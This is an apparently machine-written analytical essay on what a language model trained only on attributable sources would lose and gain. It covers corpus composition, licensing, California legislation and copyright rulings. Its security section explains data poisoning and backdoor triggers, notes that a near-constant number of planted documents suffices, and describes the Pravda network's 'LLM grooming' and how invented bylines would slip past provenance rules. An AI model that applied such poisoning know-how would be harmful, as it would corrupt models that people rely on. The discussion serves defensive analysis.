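# What an AI trained only on attributable sources would fail to know

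## What would it mean to train an AI only on attributable sources?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a corpus, the collection of text on which its developers train it. Most of that text comes from the public web, and much of it has no identifiable author. A developer could decide to use only attributable sources, meaning sources that a reader can trace to an identified person or body. That decision could mean at least five different policies, and models trained under different ones would contain rather different knowledge.

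### How a model gets its knowledge

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. This is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training program then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch.

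A language model learns facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them by hand. If it trains on many sentences about the boiling point of water, its internal numbers come to encode the figure somehow, because that improves its predictions. This takes a great deal of text. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so good estimates of what follows them need an enormous corpus, and only the internet made such corpora practical.

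The usual starting point for training data is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Its August 2026 archive alone contains 2.14 billion pages. Blogs, Wikipedia, shops and fan sites are among its most frequent sources, and nearly half of a typical month's pages are in English, according to Stoltz and colleagues. The archive leaves out pages behind a login, including a lot of social media.

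Developers combine web pages with other material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full breakdown of about 6 trillion training tokens: 76.1 percent come from Common Crawl pages, 13.6 percent from academic documents, and 6.9 percent from program code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04 percent. *OPEN-1B* (2026), on a much smaller model, puts the web's share at roughly 80 percent. The company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) classifies only 40 percent of 23.8 trillion tokens as "web", but some of the code and science text also comes from web pages. The makers of the best-known commercial models keep their proportions secret. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, they usually share little beyond the size of the corpus, its main sources and the date collection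 stopped.

The same guide treats a model's knowledge as bounded by its training data. This limit isn't strict, since a model can draw inferences from that data, and with retrieval (looking up documents when a question comes in) it can use text it never trained on. But it will not infer the contents of a particular memo or the local name of a plant. The extreme case is a model trained on no modern text. *Selective Temporal Training* (Sloan, 2025) describes small models that Hayk Grigorian trained from scratch on Victorian text. He chose not to adapt an existing model because it would have kept its modern knowledge.

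Developers already discard most of the text they collect, so a rule about sources would be one more filter among many. Reflection began with 245 billion raw pages. In the English and technical part of that material, removing near-copies and then low-scoring text cut 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. Small choices in these filters determine which areas of knowledge remain. Reflection's engineers ran a widely used set of filters on the technical web text they had chosen to keep, and found that it would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the mathematics, code and science. Those filters were designed to remove junk, so this loss was presumably unintended.

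### Five rules that people confuse

An admissibility rule decides from a text's provenance, the record of where it came from, whether it may enter the corpus. Five such rules go under names like "known sources" or "attributed data":

- An address-and-date rule admits any text if the developer can say where it stood and when it was collected.
- A licence rule admits a text if the rights holder has released it for anyone to use, change and share, or if no copyright applies.
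- An account rule admits a text if its writer used a lasting identity, which may be a pseudonym.
- A named-person rule admits a text only if an identified human being is its author.
- An institution rule admits a text if some accountable body, such as a newspaper, a court or a ministry, answers for it.

The strict reading of "attributable" is the named-person rule. A more ordinary reading accepts a named person or an accountable institution, and a loose reading also accepts lasting accounts. The table applies all five rules to five documents, counting a byline as a lasting identity.

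| Document | Address and date | Open licence | Lasting account | Named person | Accountable institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed news article | Yes | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Yes, the newspaper |
| Unsigned government report | Yes | Yes for US federal text; varies elsewhere | Only if an agency's account counts | No | Yes, the agency |
| Forum answer under a username | Yes | Depends on the site | Yes | No | No, the site only hosts it |
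| Folk remedy printed by a named collector | Yes, for the book | Yes, if the copyright has run out | Yes, for the collector | Collector yes, teller no | Only if a publisher or archive vouches for it |
| Leaked memo published by a newspaper | Yes, for the publication | Usually no | Reporter yes, leaker no | Depends on whose name counts | Yes, the newspaper |

A government report credited only to a ministry would be excluded because it counts as anonymous. US law, as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Glossary*, defines an anonymous work as one on which "no natural person is identified as author."

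The remedy and the memo expose a gap in the rules. Both reach the public by republication, under the name of someone other than the person who had the knowledge. If the collector's or reporter's name is enough, a named-person rule admits a lot of anonymous knowledge that a named person once wrote down. If the rule requires the original source's name, it excludes both documents. Anyone who proposes such a rule has to choose whose name counts, and that choice matters about as much as the rule itself.

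Only some of the five rules can be ranked from lax to strict. Nearly everything on the web passes the address-and-date rule, and whatever passes the named-person rule also passes the account rule. The licence rule doesn't fit this ranking. Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites publish their users' posts under an open licence, so the rule admits millions of answers by people known only by a username. It excludes nearly every novel, biography and textbook now in the shops, even though each has its author's name on the cover. A named-person rule would admit those books and exclude those answers.

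Licence rules also differ a good deal. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) compares several openly licensed corpora. One of them, KL3M, rejects the licence used by Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, so it consists almost entirely of government documents. Excluding that one licence comes close to selecting sources by institution.

### Licence, consent and authorship

An open licence does not show that the writer agreed to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues concede that someone who chose such a licence may never have thought about language models, though most open licences do grant rights in all media "whether now known or hereafter devised". A publisher can also consent without an open licence, for example by selling a developer access to its archive. Authors and publishers can also refuse consent for texts that are easy to attribute. Common Crawl keeps a public registry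 of the legal opt-out requests that publishers have sent it, and in 2023 the *New York Times* asked it to remove 16 million articles, as Stoltz and colleagues report.

A text can carry an open licence without naming its author. The Creative Commons licences, the most common open licences for text, require reusers to give credit, but every version from 1.0 to 4.0 requires the creator's name only "if supplied", according to Creative Commons' *Attribution comparison*. The drafting notes for version 4.0, in *4.0/Attribution and marking*, also allow for credit under a pseudonym if the licensor wants it.

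Even the licence can be hard to establish. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which somebody redistributes a work under a licence they had no right to grant. (A named-person rule would presumably face invented bylines.) They also warn that the licence on a collection often covers only the collection, while the copyright in each document stays with its writer. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, shows how easily a collection's licence can be confused with the provenance of its documents. It describes the model's corpus as openly licensed and reports giving up scale for the sake of provenance, yet 73 percent of the text is general web text from a larger, openly licensed web corpus. By Kandpal and colleagues' reasoning, that licence does not by itself settle the copyright status of any page in the corpus, and it does not identify the page's author.

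"Attribution" has two further meanings in this field. In *DataDignity* (2026), it means finding the documents that best support an answer the model has already given. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) use it to mean connecting an AI system's output with its sources, for example through footnotes with links. Neither meaning has much to do with knowing who wrote the training text. A chatbot can link to an anonymous page, and a model trained only on signed books might be unable to identify which book an answer came from.

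### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody appears to have trained a language model under a named-person rule and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without one. One reason is that the labels needed to apply such a rule are missing. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to one monthly archive, lists useful index columns that include each page's address, language and time of collection, but not its author or licence. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, observes that processing then destroys any remaining link between a line of training text and its contributor. Xue's software can preserve that link in the finished corpus, but only where the original site recorded authorship, as Wikipedia's page histories do.

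Collections with author labels are small. For *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), a study of how to recognise writers by their style, researchers gathered 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. They kept no document longer than 512 tokens, so the collection holds at most 14 billion tokens, about a quarter of one percent of what Olmo 3 trained on. Labels in such data also only have to distinguish one writer from another, so they can be usernames instead of real names.

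A clean ablation, an experiment that compares otherwise identical models trained with and without one component, would require three models. One would train on the full corpus, one on the text by named people, and one on a random sample of the full corpus the same size as the named-author text. Comparing the named-author and random-sample models would show the effect of the choice of writers, while comparing the random-sample and full-corpus models would show the effect of having less text.

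The amount of text may matter less than one would expect, because developers can repeat it. *Manacá-1B* cites earlier work in which repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for up to about four passes. Reflection's model already goes over its corpus 1.73 times on average, so a rule that removed half of the text would mean about three and a half passes, which is within that limit if the finding holds for so large a model. The effect of choosing different writers is then the more interesting unknown, but testing it is expensive. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced a model's bad behaviour to kinds of training documents, but does not test this by filtering out such documents and training again, because that was too expensive.

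What exists instead is a set of experiments with neighbouring rules, and each of them misleads in its own direction.

Tests of models trained only on openly licensed text probably understate how much know-how a named-person rule would remove, and overstate the loss of published knowledge. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of such text, keeps Stack Exchange answers, chat logs and public code but drops most journalism and recent books. If a model trained on it gives good practical help, the reason may be pseudonymous posts that a named-person rule would have removed. If it is weak on current affairs or modern literature, a model trained under a named-person rule might well do better, because it could use the missing journalism and books.

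Opt-out tests exclude sites whose owners object to collection, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may not take. Many of these owners are publishers with staff and lawyers, and their pages tend to carry bylines. The tests therefore remove a lot of attributable text and keep the anonymous text, which is nearly the opposite of training only on attributable sources. A small drop in performance suggests that other pages can replace signed journalism, but it doesn't show whether anything can replace unsigned text.

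Date tests keep only text from before some year. Most old print passed through a publisher, so these corpora partly resemble what an institution rule would produce. But a model trained on Victorian text lacks facts about antibiotics because of the text's age, not its attribution, so date tests will badly exaggerate the loss of facts. They are more useful as a guide to tone and outlook, though even there the effects of period and source type are hard to separate.

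### Facts, skill and points of view

The direction of the error matters because a model can lose different kinds of things, and facts are the most likely to survive. If an unsigned page reports a product recall and three newspapers repeat it, deleting the page doesn't remove the fact, so a count of deleted pages will overstate the number of lost facts. Facts that only an unnamed source ever wrote down are still lost.

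Practical skill is harder to replace in this way. Knowledge of how to free a seized bolt or interpret an error message is spread across thousands of exchanges in which somebody describes a symptom, tries a suggestion and reports the result. There may be no single statement for a newspaper or handbook to repeat. Kandpal and colleagues include discussion forums in their corpus partly because such text can help models follow a conversation and answer questions. A quiz about facts could miss this loss entirely, so a test for it would have to give the model a practical task.

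Values and points of view cannot be checked against a set of correct answers. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats training data as never neutral, because it carries the viewpoints of the people and institutions that produced it. The unrestricted web is also unrepresentative of humanity, because an active minority of users writes most of it, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented among them. A named-person rule would therefore replace one skewed set of voices with another. It would exclude people who cannot safely sign what they write, but also some prolific anonymous accounts that are now heavily over-represented, and it is not obvious in advance which effect would be larger.

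## How much of today's training text would such a rule remove?

A rule that admitted only text by named people would probably remove between half and three quarters of a modern training corpus. The range is wide because corpus builders seldom record authors, so any estimate depends on guessing which kinds of web page name their author.

Dolma is an English corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute built for its early Olmo models. Common Crawl pages supply 81 percent of it, program code 13 percent, posts from the discussion site Reddit 3 percent and academic papers 2 percent. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) write in *Dolma* that people probably wrote many of these texts, but "in the vast majority of cases authorship information is unavailable". They add that many writers chose to post anonymously, and that trying to infer who they are can be "ethically fraught". Better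 record-keeping could therefore recover a name that a page once displayed, but not one that the writer withheld, unless somebody used AI to identify the writer.

### What the web consists of

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) provide data for a rough count in *Organize the Web*. They had a large language model label sample pages by topic and by format, meaning the page's style, purpose and venue. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the labels and ran it over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Entertainment is the largest topic, but it makes up only 8.1 percent of tokens, compared with 7.9 percent for politics and 4.1 percent for science and technology. The formats are much less even. Personal blogs make up 22.9 percent of tokens, twice the share of product pages and two and a half times that of news articles.

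Topic and format are also nearly independent in this corpus, so a rule that removed most product pages and comment sections would reduce the text on most topics rather than eliminate a few.

The table lists all 24 formats with their shares of tokens. For two of the rules, it also gives a low and a high guess at how much of each group would remain, because the labels do not record whether a page carries a name. A page counts as signed if it shows somebody's full name, even if nobody has checked it.

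| Formats, with percent of tokens | Group total | Guess: signed by a named person | Guess: named person or accountable institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles 9.0, essays and other professional nonfiction 6.6, academic writing 2.7, personal "about" pages 1.1 | 19.4 | 60–90% | 85–100% |
| Personal blogs 22.9 | 22.9 | 15–60% | 15–60% |
| Tutorials 3.6, list articles 3.1, transcripts 2.5, creative writing 1.9 | 11.1 | 15–60% | 40–85% |
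| Product pages 11.5, encyclopedia-style articles 3.6, organisations' news 3.4, organisations' "about" pages 1.7, customer support 0.8, legal notices 0.6, software documentation 0.6, frequently asked questions 0.4 | 22.6 | 0–10% | 60–95% |
| Comment sections 8.3, user reviews 1.9, question-and-answer forums 0.8 | 11.0 | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Content listings 7.9, spam and ads 2.2, structured data 2.1, truncated pages 0.9 | 13.1 | 0% | 20–60% |
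| **All web text kept** | 100 | **17–41%** | **40–72%** |

The guess for news and professional writing allows for agency copy and unsigned notices. The guess for blogs is wide because some bloggers give a full name and others only a first name or a username. Blogs account for over two fifths of the gap between 17 and 41 percent, so counting the real names on a few thousand blogs would probably improve the estimate more than anything else. Errors in the format labels matter less, since the small program gave the same label as the large model on 91.8 percent of the pages that the large model labeled with high confidence.

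Accepting institutions as well as people roughly doubles the amount of text kept, but the largest addition is product pages. Also accepting lasting usernames would restore most of the comments, reviews and forum answers, along with the pseudonymous blogs.

Developers rarely train on text this lightly cleaned. Most apply a quality filter, which scores documents and discards those unlike a chosen sample of good text. Wettig and colleagues report the mix of formats in the text that two popular filters keep. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, doubles the share of professional nonfiction and cuts product pages to 4.1 percent. DCLM-fasttext, which selects text resembling a sample made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raises the share of comment sections to 12.4 percent. With the same guesses, a named-person rule would keep 22 to 47 percent of the text that passes FineWeb-Edu and 19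 to 47 percent of what passes DCLM-fasttext.

A whole corpus also contains material from outside the general web. The rule would keep 24 to 53 percent of all tokens in Olmo 3's corpus if it kept 17 to 47 percent of the web pages, 80 to 100 percent of the academic documents, 5 to 50 percent of the code and none of the small remainder. Even at the top of that range, the loss would be 47 percent of tokens, far more than the 8 percent or so that developers lose by honouring site owners' opt-outs.

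The share of tokens is a poor guide to what a model would lose, though. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of text formats to predict which mixture would do best on two sets of test questions, one on knowledge of many subjects and the other on common sense. The predicted best mixture had 3.5 times the original corpus's share of question-and-answer forums, where most people presumably write under usernames, and only a third of its share of news articles, which usually carry bylines. But it also had over six times the share of academic writing, nearly all of which is signed. A larger model trained on the new mixture averaged 53.4 percent across nine tests, compared with 51.6 percent for one trained on the original mixture. These results come from small models and multiple-choice tests, but there is no sign in them that signed text is generally more useful.

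### Lost names and false licences

The estimate covers pages that carry a name on the live web. A developer who works from a finished corpus will find far fewer. Soldaini and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs from Dolma's web text, giving as an example "the byline under all articles by the same author". This removes the bylines of prolific journalists but may leave the byline of a journalist with only one article in the corpus. They also removed identical copies of whole documents, such as a news article carried by several newspapers. The remaining copy may not come from the newspaper that first published it, so even a correct web address can point to the wrong institution.

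Dolma keeps the address of each web page. For academic papers it keeps an identifier that leads to a catalogue entry, and for the old books from Project Gutenberg it keeps the title, so a developer could look up who wrote them. Those papers and books make up about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and a developer who refused everything without such a ready record would keep little else. Some of the loss could be reversed by using the addresses to retrieve the original web pages from Common Crawl and searching them for bylines, but this would require processing billions of documents again.

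Records that do survive can be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the openly licensed Common Pile, rejected three well-known sources because they could not be confident that the licence came from the copyright holder:

- OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works that has a record of inaccurate licence information
- YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts
- a copy of discussions from the technology forum Hacker News on Kaggle, a site where people share datasets

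Instead of using YouTube Commons, Kandpal and colleagues selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons markers, but this produced many false matches. A page might credit one openly licensed photograph while the article itself was under ordinary copyright. So they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those that had released everything under a Creative Commons licence.

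The open licences on Dolma and FineWeb, another large web corpus, cover only the collections, so someone would still have to check the licence of each document. Common Corpus, a multilingual collection, does not keep full licence information for every document, so an outsider cannot easily check it. Program code is easier to check because its repositories usually carry a machine-readable licence, which articles, books and web pages rarely have.

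Careful people also disagree about which records to trust. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 154.6 billion tokens of openly licensed German text and accepted both OpenAlex and YouTube Commons. The YouTube transcripts supply 9.4 percent of the tokens. They concede that trusting a stated licence without an independent audit risks misattribution, and they try to limit the risk by relying on national libraries, universities, government agencies and similar providers. Their stricter standards also cut the German text they took from Common Corpus from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion, though some of that loss reflects the quality of the text rather than bad licences.

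These failures all concern licences, but authorship records probably fail in much the same way. Someone who uploads another person's video under a false licence usually does so from their own account, so a program that collects names would record the uploader as the author.

### Could a law demand the missing information?

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, already requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Developers must disclose whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. In *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) count 12 categories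 of disclosure, including data sources and personal information, and note that companies that substantially modify or fine-tune another company's model must also comply. The summary need not identify any author. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer used a particular work still has to sue.

The later bill, AB 412, would have gone much further. The 28 May 2026 version required developers to keep a list of the copyrighted works in their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, called this impossible. In a letter to the state Senate, EFF (2026) argued that nobody can search the US Copyright Office's records automatically and in bulk, and that an owner may register a work after the developer has searched. It also pointed to public websites with millions of posts and "no reliable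 copyright information at all", where a forum user might post an original story without any sign of who owns it. Mullin (2026) wrote in EFF's public statement, *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, that the bill demanded information that "often does not exist".

Supporters replied at a hearing on 8 June, which CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, called the matter "a supply chain issue" and said the aerospace industry tracks billions of parts over the life of an aircraft. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told the senators that the big storage companies already sell well-established software for finding identical or very similar files.

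By then the bill's sponsor had accepted amendments that dropped the list. Under the new version, a copyright owner would send the developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of particular works, and the developer would have 30 days to search its data for substantially similar copies. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that any such search will miss copies and report false ones, because it must recognise a work exactly yet tolerate alterations. The bill did not become law. A committee held it back on 13 August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), and the legislative session has since ended, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

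The amendment answers much of EFF's objection, but it would not help a developer apply a named-author rule. Zhao's method works because the owner already has the work and only needs to check whether the corpus contains a copy. Under a named-author rule, a developer would have to find out who wrote each of billions of documents, and matching files would help only if somebody had already identified the author of a matching copy. The comparison with aircraft fails for a similar reason, because a manufacturer can number a part when making it, but most web text never had a label that a developer could trace back.

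EFF's argument doesn't fully apply here either. Its hardest cases concern copyright registration, which a reader can't see on the page, whereas a byline is often visible. A developer who must list every copyrighted work also breaks the law if the information doesn't exist, but one who may train only on attributable text can comply by leaving out doubtful text. The model then knows less.

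## What would be gained by admitting only attributable sources?

A developer who accepted that loss of knowledge would hope for a model that is harder to sabotage, easier to correct and easier to defend in court. The security argument is probably the strongest, but it depends on somebody checking the attributions. The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because the two major American court decisions of 2026 on training data both concerned text whose source was well known.

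### Planted documents

Anyone can publish a web page, and a crawler may well copy it. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means planting documents in a corpus to change what a model learns. A common goal is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user's input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled some percentage of the corpus. On that assumption, a larger corpus is harder to poison, since even 0.001% of 6 trillion tokens is 60 million tokens.

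Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models are harder to poison in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and gave larger models more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. An attack needed nearly the same number of planted documents at every size, so the attacker's share of the corpus could shrink as the corpus grew. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining.

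This is the best evidence that supporters of strict provenance have. If a small batch of bad documents is enough to corrupt a model, a developer can't count on good text to outweigh them and has to keep them out. Unsigned pages on unknown sites are presumably the easiest way to get such documents into the training data.

How much a rule would help depends on how hard it is to evade. Suppose an attack needs *k* documents in the corpus, and the rule lets through a fraction *q* of those the attacker plants. The attacker then has to plant *k*/*q* documents. A rule that stops 99 percent of them multiplies the work by 100, which would deter someone typing by hand but few people with a language model. The attacker can also raise *q* by inventing bylines, which takes no effort. The rule becomes a serious obstacle only if the developer verifies identities and also limits how many documents one new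 identity can contribute. Otherwise a single false or stolen name could be used for the whole batch.

Verification would also shrink the corpus well below the 17 to 41 percent of web text that might remain if nobody checked the names. A developer could probably verify only a small fraction of bloggers.

A strict rule would shrink the corpus, but that shouldn't make the attacker's job much easier. Each planted document that gets through would make up a larger share of the text, which should matter little if the attack depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share.

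The experiments are a limited guide to other kinds of manipulation. Their largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones, and a backdoor is unusually easy to teach. Its trigger can be a string that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document contradicts the poisoned ones. A false story about a well-reported war has to compete with thousands of accurate accounts, and these results don't imply that a small batch of articles would outweigh them.

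### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites, seems to have tried to influence chatbots by publishing a very large number of articles. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million of them in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The network writes nothing original and instead republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project had already warned that the network's intended audience appeared to be chatbots, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

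In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of answers. A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), found a much lower rate. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a quick test of two of NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

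The two teams asked different questions of different sets of chatbots, and the later study was small, so neither percentage is a good estimate of what ordinary users see. The later study's explanation for the cases it did find is more useful than either figure. Its researchers blame data voids, subjects on which a search turns up few results from legitimate sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, describes hostile states targeting such gaps.

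If data voids are the main cause, a strict rule could make the problem worse. On an obscure subject, unsigned posts by local people may be the only independent accounts, and a named-person rule would remove them. An institution rule could still admit a state news agency's version. Neither rule would stop a chatbot that searches the web while answering from finding a Pravda page, even if its developer kept that page out of the training corpus. Tests of finished chatbots don't cleanly separate the effects of training from those of search.

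Supporters have a better argument based on how such stories spread. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a kind of laundering in which a false narrative passes through many fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up and reinforce it. This works because each republication hides where the story came from. A developer with a record of each article's origin could see that a huge number of pages came from a handful of sources, and could count the sources instead of the pages. But this requires a record of copying, not just author names, because each copy can carry a new name.

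### Checking, correcting and suing

A reader who knows the source of a claim can look at the source's other work, ask for its evidence or find out who funds it. The source can publish a correction, and a court can order it to pay damages if it has defamed somebody. People who face those consequences presumably take more care. Hardinges and Bejan make a related case for crediting sources in AI answers. They say it lets people verify claims, respects other people's work and directs readers and money to that work.

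Naming authors makes a false claim easier to investigate but doesn't prevent its publication. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors that falsely suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. With named authors and a respected publisher, the paper would pass both a named-person rule and an institution rule. Because it was signed, a journalist and then the British medical regulator could investigate Wakefield, who lost the right to practise. The journal didn't retract the paper until 2010.

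Retracting the paper also does not change a model already trained on it. The developer would have to remove the paper and train again, or supply the retraction through retrieval. Even with the paper removed, the training data would still contain the newspaper articles and web pages that repeated its suggestion, many of them also signed.

The threat of a lawsuit probably carries over least well. If a chatbot defames somebody, the obvious defendant is the company that runs it, which is identifiable whatever the corpus contains. Suing the writer of a training document would mean proving that the document caused the false answer, which is usually impossible with current tools.

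### Tracing an answer to its training text

The simplest tracing tool searches the corpus for runs of words that also appear in the model's answer. A long exact match proves that the corpus contained those words, but not that the model learned them from the matching document, since the same sentence may appear on hundreds of pages. The search also misses any document whose content the model has paraphrased.

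Other tools estimate influence, meaning how much a document changed the chance of a given answer. Training on a document *d* shifts the model's internal numbers by −η∇*L*(*d*). Here *L* is the penalty for poor predictions, ∇*L* lists how the penalty would change if each number rose slightly, and η is the size of the step. To a first approximation, that shift changes the penalty on an answer *a* by

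−η ∇*L*(*a*) · ∇*L*(*d*)

If the product of the two lists is positive, the penalty on the answer falls, so the document made the answer more likely. Adding up the products from each time the model trained on the document gives a rough score for its influence on the answer.

The score is rough because it ignores how later training builds on or undoes each step. For a common fact, the influence may also be spread over thousands of documents, none of which matters much alone. The convincing test is to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this is usually too expensive.

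Even a perfect trace would show only where an answer came from, not whether the document was true or whether the person named on it wrote it. A web address is often enough for removing poisoned training data, because a developer who finds a planted page can delete it along with everything else from the same site. A verified name would also let the developer find the same writer's work on other sites, which is a real but fairly narrow advantage.

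Attribution is much easier when a system looks up its sources while answering. Hardinges and Bejan describe how Claude splits retrieved material into numbered chunks and cites the chunks that support a claim. Small models from the company Pleias write the answer and the supporting quotation together, so the quotation may not match the source exactly. Many systems still attribute sources poorly. In a study that Hardinges and Bejan cite, leading search-enabled models gave no attribution in more than 30 percent of their responses. None of these methods requires restricting the training text.

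### Consent and the courts

A developer can ask a known owner for permission, pay for it, or respect a refusal. Copyright owners focus on markets. In a brief in the Thomson Reuters case, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that unlicensed training undermines an established market for licensed training data. American courts have moved some way towards this view.

The most important ruling so far came on 29 September 2026 from the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors at Thomson Reuters write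 for its Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them "was not fair" under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that the trial court had taken a similar view in 2025, holding that harm to a potential market for training data was enough. Under this reasoning, every licence a developer buys could strengthen the case against unlicensed training, because it is further evidence of a market that such training might harm.

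Mills goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw, using the headnotes for a very similar purpose. ROSS's system also produced no text of its own. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, expects the analysis to reach further. By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, the court refused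 on 2 December to rehear the case, and ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it.

The other decision came after authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for downloading pirated copies of their books. Before the case settled, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on legally bought books but may not use pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). On 20 July 2026 the court approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but keep any claims about Claude's output or Anthropic's later conduct. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports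 that several people have appealed, and The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement sets no precedent for other companies.

Both cases give developers a reason to buy licences but little reason to adopt a named-person rule. Nearly all the pirated books had authors' names on their covers, so the rule would have admitted them. It would have excluded the headnotes, but only because they appear under the company's name instead of an editor's. The judges' opinions that ROSS searched are signed and free of copyright. A developer worried about lawsuits would do better to record how it obtained each copy and on what terms.

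The settlement shows that owners of published books are easy to find. The administrator used publishers' lists, authors' groups, book-number registries and copyright records, and reached potential owners of 99.5 percent of the works. Its estimated expenses for the whole job were about $15 million, or $31 a book. At $31 a page, the same work for one monthly Common Crawl archive of 2.14 billion pages would cost about $66 billion. This comparison is crude because the $31 also covers publicity and handling claims, but the owner of a web page could easily be harder to find.

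A rule that admits only text signed by named people could even work against consent. A developer that trains on signed text without asking, and leaves out everything unsigned, takes work only from people who put their names to it. A blogger who objected could keep future posts out of the corpus by removing the byline.

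## What folk, practical and oral knowledge has no named author?

A lot of useful knowledge has no particular author who could be named in a byline or claim copyright. People pass on everyday know-how, such as how to carry a full cup upstairs or tell when milk has turned, without thinking of it as anyone's. Craft and local knowledge belongs to smaller groups, like the people who fish one estuary or repair one make of tractor. Oral tradition is what a community hands down by speech, including histories, songs and sailing directions, often with rules about who may tell it.

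Much of this knowledge has never been written down, so even a model trained on every page in the world would lack it. A rule that admits only attributable sources can keep only the written part out of a corpus.

### How much of it text can hold

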